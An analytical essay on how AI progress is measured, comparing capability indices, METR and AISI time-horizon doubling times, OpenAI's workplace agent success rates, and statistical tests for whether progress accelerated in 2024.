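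The mix can therefore shift without anybody intending it. If models saturated the coding benchmarks first, frontier models' scores would depend increasingly on mathematics. In the example, the yearly rate would rise from 15 points towards 20, and the chart would show an acceleration even though neither field had sped up.

How questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the combined measure. Ho and colleagues use a model's average score on each benchmark, not its answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give the same questions almost twice the weight.

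### Who can check the ECI, AECI and MCI?

Anthropic and METR have their own indices, and these differ from the ECI in the tests and models they cover.

| Index | Benchmarks | Models | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks, with results from Epoch AI and outside sources | Released models from many companies | Anyone, using Epoch AI's published scores and the published code |
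| AECI | Anthropic's selection, including internal benchmarks | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | Anthropic, and reviewers to whom it gives access |
| MCI | METR's evaluations of skills relevant to AI research | Released models | Outsiders can test the same models, though not necessarily on the same tasks |

METR's MCI appears in its November 2026 update, where Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method in an appendix. The MCI focuses on AI research, so it is more relevant than the ECI to whether AI could speed up its own development, and less relevant to progress in other fields. A point on the MCI may not equal a point on the ECI, so relating the two rates of progress would require comparing models that have both scores.

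Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the AECI differs from the ECI. His best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps), while mathematics has more influence on the ECI at the frontier. If so, a company that concentrates on coding agents would appear to improve faster on the AECI than on the ECI.

Todd also passed on a claim that Anthropic set its scale incorrectly, by giving 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original from June. Epoch AI gives the later version 134.3. If Anthropic made this mistake and kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a 15.7-point gap to 20 points, which makes every rate in AECI points about 27% too high compared with the ECI. The error would not change the ratio between two AECI rates, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast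 since October 2025, because both rates are stretched equally.

That ratio depends on which models the analysis includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a ratio of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's ratio was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the AECI may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to verify.

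Outsiders can't repeat METR's calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the response of Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He confirmed that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

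Two indices can also seem to disagree because a model is being compared with different trends. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, while outside estimates put it roughly on trend on the ECI. A reader replied that the ECI estimate was converted from Anthropic's AECI figures, so both came from the same data. The model was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend but close to the trend for all companies, as would be expected if Anthropic were catching up with the others.

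OpenAI also has an in-house version of the ECI. Frontier models have improved on it by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article compares this with Epoch AI's 14 points a year, but that figure covers a longer period. Epoch AI's own scores rose by 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. Matching the periods therefore removes only about a third of the gap. The remaining difference, roughly 1.5 points a year, is small enough to come from a different choice of benchmarks or from errors in the two models' scores.

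## Do different fields show the same doubling time?

METR measured its seven-month doubling time on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI could be improving at a different pace in other fields. In July 2025 METR therefore estimated time horizons on nine other benchmarks in science, mathematics, computer use, robotics and self-driving. It found similar exponential trends in these fields, but the horizons differed in length.

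Two fields that improve at the same pace can still be years apart. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, so if both fields double every seven months, the one behind would reach any given horizon nearly six years after the one ahead.

### Estimating a horizon without human times

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry out long tasks, found only a small set of benchmarks that report how long people take on each task. For the others, an analyst has to estimate these times and may have only one overall score per model to compare them with.

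OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on an ordinary computer, shows what such an estimate involves. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. These scores are old, and date from a time when the best software horizons were around an hour. Suppose that every task takes 112 seconds and that success falls with length as steeply as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's software tasks, where β was 0.405. A score of 40% then gives

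ln(0.4 / 0.6) = 0.405 × log₂(H / 112 seconds)

The left side is −0.405, so H is half of 112 seconds, or 56 seconds. That is about 1/64 of an hour, which would put computer use six doublings behind software.

The borrowed value of β affects the estimated pace as well as the estimated level. If the score rose from 40% to 70% in a year, the log-odds would rise by 1.25. At 0.405 per doubling, that is 3.1 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. Halving β would give 6.2 doublings, or one every 1.9 months, from the same scores. When all the tasks on a benchmark take people about equally long, β can't be estimated from its scores, so the doubling time depends on the value assumed for β.

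If models do equally well on short and long tasks, the slope of the success curve, β, is zero, and no single length separates the tasks a model usually completes from those it usually fails. Models may still be improving quickly in such a field, but a time horizon can't measure that improvement.

Computer use seems to lie between this case and software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark with longer tasks, compares how hard its tasks are for people and for AI agents. Agents found 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people hard as well, along with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Length therefore helps predict failure, but agents also struggle with many tasks that people find easy, because they have to interpret the screen and respond as it changes.

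Agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer, but human time predicted their success less well. According to the paper, trends in software horizons apply only partly to computer use. A model that became much better at reading screens could improve on both short and long tasks, and a doubling time would describe that gain poorly.

### The UK's cybersecurity series

Cybersecurity has the most detailed record outside general software. In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. This raises the implied growth in task length from 2.8x to 5.9x a year.

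The estimates come from AISI's "narrow" suite, a set of self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking websites. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its main measure is the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so AISI would expect the model to complete four out of five similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

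The fall from 8 months to 4.7 may not mean that progress sped up between November and February. AISI measured the February figure from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but gives no starting date for the November figure. If the November estimate also covered earlier, slower years, dropping them would explain part of the fall. The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, all well below 8.

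Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five. Because the models had almost no failures on the long tasks, the upper limits of their horizons are very uncertain.

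AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but recent models benefit most from having more tokens, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

A separate study by the research firm Lyptus shows how much the token budget can affect a model's measured time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured for the period since 2024.

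In an April 2026 letter to businesses, British ministers simplified AISI's work into a warning that AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every eight months earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. Doubling every four months means 8x growth a year, compared with the 5.9x implied by AISI's February estimate. The doubling is in the length of certain test tasks, and nobody has shown that the harm an attacker could do doubles with it.

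### Results since April without a doubling time

AISI's later evidence comes mainly from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

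The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking". AISI also saw no evidence that this acceleration would slow. But the Zero Energy results don't give a doubling time, because they show only that some models can finish one large task and another can't.

A model's success rate on a task with many steps can also jump when its skill improves gradually. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't retry, it finishes about 3% of its runs. At 99% per step, it finishes 72%. The change from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy therefore shows that the Astra models are better at such attacks, but it doesn't show how many doublings they improved by.

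The test conditions also favoured the models in some ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the test may also understate what the models can do, since larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. If tests become too easy this quickly, researchers may never collect the series of partial successes they need to estimate a trend.

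### A slower trend for answers without reasoning

*Think Fast* (2026) measured what models can do without a chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out. On questions that models had to answer directly, the time horizon doubled about once a year. Estimates of the doubling time for separate subject categories ranged from 246 to 387 days, or growth of 2.8x to 1.9x a year.

These differences between subjects may be noise, since some categories contain only a few benchmarks. When the researchers added tasks in which models act over several turns, the overall doubling time fell by around 50 days to 319, with an interval from 155 to 612 days. That interval is wider than the range of doubling times across subjects. The slow overall pace is better supported, because it changed little when the researchers left out any single model or benchmark.

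This trend describes a way of using models rather than a field of work. It still shows that progress can be regular and exponential but much slower than in software or cybersecurity.

### Which doubling times can we compare?

The table lists the doubling times, converted to months. It also includes computer use, for which *OSWorld 2.0* reports success rates rather than a trend over time.

| Field | Measure | Period | Doubling time | Source |
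|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% horizon | Since 2019 | 6.4 months | METR |
| Software | 50% horizon | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | METR |
| Software | 80% horizon | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | AISI, from METR's data |
| Cybersecurity | 50% horizon | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | Lyptus, in The Decoder |
| Cybersecurity | 50% horizon | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | Lyptus, in The Decoder |
| Cybersecurity | 50% and 80% horizons | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | AISI |
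| Cybersecurity | 80% horizon | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Several subjects, answers without reasoning | Time horizon | Study of June 2026 | 8 to 13 months | *Think Fast* |
| Computer use | Success rate by human difficulty | Study of June 2026 | None | *OSWorld 2.0* |

METR's and Lyptus's figures since 2019 can be compared fairly because Lyptus followed METR's method and both use a 50% threshold. Software horizons grew about 3.6x a year over this period and cyber horizons about 2.3x. Software horizons also grew faster than cyber horizons from 2024 onward. Both fields grew faster in the later period, with doubling times shorter by a factor of 2.2 for software and 1.7 for cybersecurity when measured from 2024 instead of 2019.

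AISI's two 80% figures are closer, at 4.2 months for software and 4.7 for cybersecurity. Both use data starting in late 2024, although the models differ slightly and METR's tasks don't have AISI's token limit. The half-month difference is smaller than the range AISI got by leaving out single models, so it isn't a reason to think either field improved faster.

METR estimates a doubling time of 2.9 months for software. AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's data, using a higher threshold, a later starting date and a different set of models. These choices change the estimate by 1.3 months, more than twice the 0.5-month difference between AISI's figures for the two fields, 4.2 and 4.7. Comparing METR's 2.9 months with AISI's 4.7 would therefore exaggerate how much faster software was improving.

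A field's doubling time can also depend on where its horizons fall on the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon of 16 minutes lies in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, AISI's series may have grown quickly in 2025 partly because models were crossing that stretch.

### A common cause, or a choice of benchmarks?

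The simplest explanation for similar trends is that the same general models are used for software, science and mathematics. When a new model reasons better, its scores rise in many fields at once. This would explain why METR found similar growth rates in fields with different levels of performance, since each field could have its own starting point but benefit from the same improvements.

*Think Fast* gives some support to this view. If growth is much slower when models have to answer directly, part of the faster growth elsewhere probably comes from reasoning and tool use, which help with both software and cyberattacks. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and periods also differ.

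A common cause makes the agreement weaker confirmation. If a company releases an unusually strong model that raises the trend in both software and cybersecurity, both increases reflect the same event. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, so its trend and AISI's overlap in subject as well as in models. Their agreement is good evidence that neither organisation made a large error of its own, but weak evidence about fields that neither has tested.

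The choice of benchmarks could also create some of the agreement, because researchers can estimate a trend only if scores change enough to measure. Suppose models score 10% on two new benchmarks, each with 100 tasks of equal length, and β is 0.405 on both. If the horizon doubles every 4 months in one field, the score rises to 56% after two years. If it doubles every 24 months in the other, the score rises to only 14%, and a gain of four tasks out of 100 could easily be chance. Researchers would see a clear trend on the first benchmark but might abandon the second as too hard. If the horizon doubled every month, the score would reach 90% in under a year, and researchers would soon stop using that benchmark too.

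The need for automatic scoring narrows the choice further. Lee notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic test. Developers can also train models on tasks that a program can score, so training may work best in the fields that are easiest to measure.

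This selection would better explain why very slow fields are missing from the table than why the two 80% figures are so close. *Think Fast* shows a clear trend with a doubling time of about a year, so a benchmark doesn't need a doubling time of four or five months to produce one. Software and cybersecurity more likely show a similar pace because they have models in common. To test more fairly whether other fields keep up, researchers would have to choose the fields before seeing any scores and report all of them, including those where nothing improved.

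## Does the measured pace hold in real work?

Unlike most benchmark tasks, much real work has no automatic test of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes capabilities as increasing very rapidly "in some sense" but leaves open how this translates into real-world impact. At the time, AI systems couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

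METR's researchers also listed ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary jobs. The tasks are scored automatically, none involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes heavily. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes this list and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. But the list doesn't show how much these differences matter. Measuring that requires success rates from real workplaces, and AI companies began to publish some in September 2026.

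### How OpenAI scores its agents' work

OpenAI's researchers now give many of their tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company first measured the agents' success. It used an AI classifier to judge whether they had succeeded, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the success rates in either direction. METR mostly times people and scores the results with a program, whereas OpenAI estimated both the time and the success.

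The September figures also counted successes that needed human help. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own, which is closer to how METR tests models. Task lengths are again based on estimates of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

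| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9x |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6x |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a 72% success rate for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. The rate was lowest, at 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

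These differences make the rise since March harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose that all tasks of a given length were either monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, or code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents got no better at either job. That is almost as large as the 23-point rise OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

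The mix seems to have moved in this direction. OpenAI's September report found that the use of agents grew in every category of research between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two types of work with the highest success rates in the November report. But researchers may also have started to delegate harder tasks of the same length as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI would need to track success on a fixed mix of tasks to separate these effects.

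The success rates may also be too high in general. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such mistakes, it counts failures as successes.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these records contradict the best-known forecasts. He estimates that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and that at Google the figure is 9 minutes. He also converts ECI scores into METR time horizons. The projected 80% horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overshoots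 by a factor of more than 100.

Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Such failures shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. If one request in ten is too unclear for any agent to complete, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a success curve with a slope, β, of 0.46, such requests make the 80% horizon 2.8 times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.4 times shorter.

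Part of the remaining gap comes from using different people's working speeds to measure task length. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such experts, a ten-hour task by METR's measure might be a one-hour task by OpenAI's. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would cut Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. But the usual difference could be much smaller, and it's unclear from OpenAI's reports whose working speed the estimates assume.

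Some of the gap appears even without a projection. On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, so METR's curve predicts at least 80% success on tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of that length in October. The models come from different companies, but OpenAI's researchers could use models several months newer. This is good evidence that agents did worse on OpenAI's research tasks than on METR's tasks of the same nominal length. OpenAI has also reported such a difference, according to Newsroom America.

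Naam also claims that AI is improving more slowly at real work. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted, so the gap is widening. Google published figures for only one period, so its data can support his claim about the level but not his claim about the pace.

### What two success rates can show

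OpenAI's results for March and October can support both a fast and a slow account of progress. The calculation below fits METR's logistic curve to the two length bands in each month. It is only illustrative, because two points always fit such a curve exactly, and three of the four resulting horizons (80% and 50% for each month) lie well outside the bands.

Each band needs a single length, and the geometric mean of its limits is a natural choice. This puts the shorter band at √(2 × 4) = 2.83 hours, or 170 minutes, and the longer one at √(4 × 8) = 5.66 hours, exactly one doubling apart. In March, the log-odds of success were −1.208 in the shorter band and −1.901 in the longer one, so

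β = 1.901 − 1.208 = 0.693

The log-odds of success are zero at the 50% horizon. Reaching that from the shorter band takes 1.208 / 0.693 = 1.74 halvings of the task length, which gives about 51 minutes. At the 80% horizon the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. Reaching that takes another 2.00 halvings, which gives about 13 minutes.

In October the log-odds were −0.160 and −0.619, so β had fallen to 0.459. The 50% horizon was then 0.160 / 0.459 = 0.35 doublings below 170 minutes, or 133 minutes (2.2 hours). Because the curve was flatter, the 80% horizon was another 3.02 doublings lower, at only 16 minutes.

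On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled every 5 months and the 80% horizon every 19 months. Someone who needs agents to succeed at least half the time would see rapid progress, while someone who needs them to be reliable would see very little. The 16-minute figure matches Naam's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because his includes an upward correction and the one calculated here doesn't.

The slow growth at 80% depends on the change in slope, and the evidence for that change is weak. The gap between the two bands was 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October. A gap of that size is a smaller difference in log-odds near 50% than near 20%, so the fitted curve becomes flatter. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, a shared slope usually predicted METR's data better. If the slope was the same in both months, the best single value is 0.576, the average of the two months' slopes, and the results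 are very different.

| Fit | Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| Separate slopes | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| One shared slope | 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| One shared slope | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With a shared slope, the predicted success rates are 22% and 14% in March and 47% and 34% in October. All four are within two percentage points of what OpenAI reported. Whether the 80% horizon barely moved or quadrupled therefore depends on differences this small.

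Even rounding in the reported success rates makes the 80% horizon uncertain. A reported 46% could be anywhere from 45.5% to 46.5%. Allowing for this in all four rates, the separate curves put the 80% horizon between 9 and 17 minutes in March and between 12 and 21 minutes in October, so it could have fallen or more than doubled. The 50% horizon is much more reliable, especially in October, when success in the shorter band was already close to 50%. To measure the 80% horizon properly, OpenAI would need success rates for tasks that take people between a few minutes and an hour.

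### Tasks that call for judgement

OpenAI's classifier could look for evidence that a program ran or a question got an answer. Other research work is harder to score because experts may disagree about whether the result is good. Such work matters especially for the pace of AI research, where someone has to choose which ideas to pursue and judge whether an experiment's result is meaningful.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

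The two statements are hard to reconcile if a design must be useful to METR to pass the bar, but compatible if it only has to be competent. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so its account supports some improvement over the year, but not the stronger claim that AI models now design useful evaluations.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The task tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning when no program can check the answer. An automated researcher would need this skill to review its own ideas.

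Neither result gives a doubling time, because moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a change between grades, and nobody knows how many such steps separate a model from an expert. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

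OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in the November report. Agents still lacked "research taste", they said, and produced low-quality work that people had to review closely before using it on a larger scale, according to Infobae. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Such interviews can show that the agents' role changed between the two models, but not by how much.

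### Why benchmark trends may still be informative

A defender of benchmark trends can accept that real work is harder and still expect agents to improve at it at a similar pace. If agents' horizons at work are always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, both have the same doubling time. Horizons at work are then about five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling. ErnestScribbler's corrections to METR's human times likewise changed the horizons much more than the doubling time. Naam accepts the arithmetic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His disagreement with the forecasts therefore depends mainly on whether the gap is growing.

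The evidence that the gap exists is much better than the evidence that it is growing. The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is a projection from ECI scores, so a mistake in the conversion could make the gap seem to widen. In the workplace data, OpenAI's two bands give a doubling time of 3.5 to 5 months for the 50% horizon, depending on the slope, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest benchmark figure. Four success rates from a changing mix of tasks can't confirm that the two trends match, but they don't show a large difference at 50%.

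A flat 80% horizon may also be temporary. In late 2025 it seemed stuck, with Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, but a few months later Mythos Preview's was 4 hours. METR had changed its tasks in between, so we can't calculate an exact growth rate from the two figures. Still, the new tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise, and extrapolating from the apparent stagnation would have produced a forecast that was much too low.

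Agents can also become much more useful while their 80% horizon stays short, because people can check the work and redo it. Suppose a researcher has a six-hour task and needs half an hour to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds 13% of the time, the researcher's expected time is 0.5 + 0.87 × 6 = 5.7 hours, which saves about 17 minutes. At 35% success, it is 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours, which saves more than an hour and a half. This assumes the half hour is enough to catch every failure. Where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, even an 80% horizon is too lenient, and Naam's concern about reliability matters more.

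OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents valuable despite the agents' failures. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. The answers are hypothetical and come from employees of a company that sells the agents, so they are better evidence of how much the staff like using the agents than of how much the agents speed up research.

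METR has tested whether better models also do better in a live project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models the already optimised code and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

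METR estimated that people need roughly 16 hours of work for each percentage point, so Opus 4.8's gain was equivalent to about 24 hours of human work, though METR considers the human figure very uncertain. The newer models did better here, as they do on benchmarks, and the gain was far larger than one would expect from a 16-minute horizon. But the speedrun has an exact numerical score, which lets an agent try many changes and keep whatever works. The result supports using benchmark trends for real optimisation problems of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about work such as designing METR's next evaluation.

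## Has the pace of AI progress changed, and what evidence would show it?

People who say that AI progress has sped up may mean either of two things. One is that the frontier began to advance about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. The other is that progress sped up again from late 2025, starting at Anthropic. The evidence on the 2024 claim covers dozens of public models from several companies over more than two years. The evidence on the later claim covers only about a year, and much of it comes from a single company, so someone could accept the first claim and still doubt the second. Both claims also depend on how progress is measured, usually in ECI points or doublings of the time horizon.

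### One line or two?

The simplest test for a break compares two descriptions of the same data. One is a straight line, y = a + b·t. The other is a line that bends at a date t*:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t*)

Before t* the last term is zero and the slope is b. Afterwards the slope is b + c. The two pieces meet at t*, so this formula allows a change of pace but not a jump.

The bent line never fits worse than the straight one, because it becomes the straight line when c is zero. Even a steady trend will seem to bend a little if the analyst can put t* wherever the noise turns upwards. To support a real bend, the errors therefore have to shrink by more than this extra freedom would explain. Two standard scores, AIC and BIC, test for this by adding a penalty for every number estimated from the data. A lower score is better, and BIC usually has the larger penalty.

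Epoch AI ran this test on the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend in the line, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The new pace was 1.85 times the old one, which Epoch AI rounds to an acceleration of 90%.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
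|---|---|---|
| Numbers estimated | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The AIC scores favour the bent line by 13.5 to 1 and the BIC scores by 5.7 to 1, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. Both scores count the bend's date as one of the four estimated numbers, but this only partly corrects for searching 5,000 dates. The AIC scores imply that the bend reduced the total squared error by about 42%. If Epoch AI had named the date in advance, noise around a steady trend would produce a reduction this large about 0.7% of the time. Trying many dates makes such a reduction more likely, but the 5,000 dates amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tries, because moving the bend by a day hardly changes the fit to 17 points. With five independent tries, the probability would be about 3.5%, and with ten, about 7%.

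A better correction is to simulate thousands of steady trends with the same amount of noise, repeat the whole search for a bend on each, and count how often the best bend improves the fit at least as much as the one found in the real data.

Epoch AI checked whether the result depended on a few models by resampling the frontier data 2,000 times. A bent trend line scored better than a straight one about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. In a similar exercise with the full dataset, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the change could have come anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024, so its direction is much more certain than its size or date.

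Progress was uneven before the pace changed, which probably makes the date of the change harder to find. On Epoch AI's scale, the frontier score rose 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, then less than one point by the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The average of 8.3 points a year includes both periods.

### How precise is a slope?

A slope estimated from a few models can be very inaccurate even when each measurement is fairly good. Suppose five models come out at equal intervals over a year, and each measured time horizon is typically off by half a doubling. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its error, is

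σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where σ is the error in one measurement, t is a release date and t̄ is the average date. The models lie −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years from the middle of the period. The squares of these distances add up to 0.625, so the standard error is 0.5 / √0.625, or about 0.6 doublings a year.

A 95% interval extends about 1.2 doublings a year on either side of the estimate. If the measured pace is 2 doublings a year, the true pace could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2, so we can't tell from these data whether it is 2 or 3. Comparing two such years is harder still, because both slopes have errors. The standard error of the difference is 0.9, almost as large as the change from 2 to 3.

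An estimate of a model's time horizon could realistically be off by half a doubling. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon runs from 67 to 271 minutes, which corresponds to a standard error of about that size.

Waiting improves the estimate more than testing extra models does. Spreading the same five models over two years would halve the standard error to 0.3. An analyst would need 28 models to reach that precision within one year.

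### The 2024 break on four measures

A bent line may fit the data better than a straight one only because the true trend is a smooth curve. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore compared eight descriptions of progress: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that steepen over time.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. For METR's time horizons, for example, it fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and predicted the time horizons of later models. It then repeated the process, adding one observation each time. The main score was the average error for models released within the next six months. A curve that fits noise tends to predict badly, so this method discourages needless complexity without a separate penalty.

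The study covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The table also includes the break dates and sizes that Epoch AI estimated in a separate test by fitting two joined lines.

| Measure | Best description | Change for reasoning models | Estimate with two joined lines |
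|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Separate lines | A jump, then a slope about 2–3x as steep | April 2024, 1.85x |
| METR 50% horizon | Separate lines | A jump, then a slope about 2–3x as steep | October 2024, 1.4x |
| Mathematics index | Separate lines | A jump, then a slope about 2–3x as steep | No separate estimate |
| WeirdML V2 index | One straight line | None | No separate estimate |

Epoch AI called the evidence on the first three measures strong. It tested its ranking of the curves by leaving out single observations or blocks of data and checking whether a different curve then fit best. Several of the smooth curves fit almost as well as the best one, so the study gives no precise growth rate. The overall conclusions also held when Epoch AI used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

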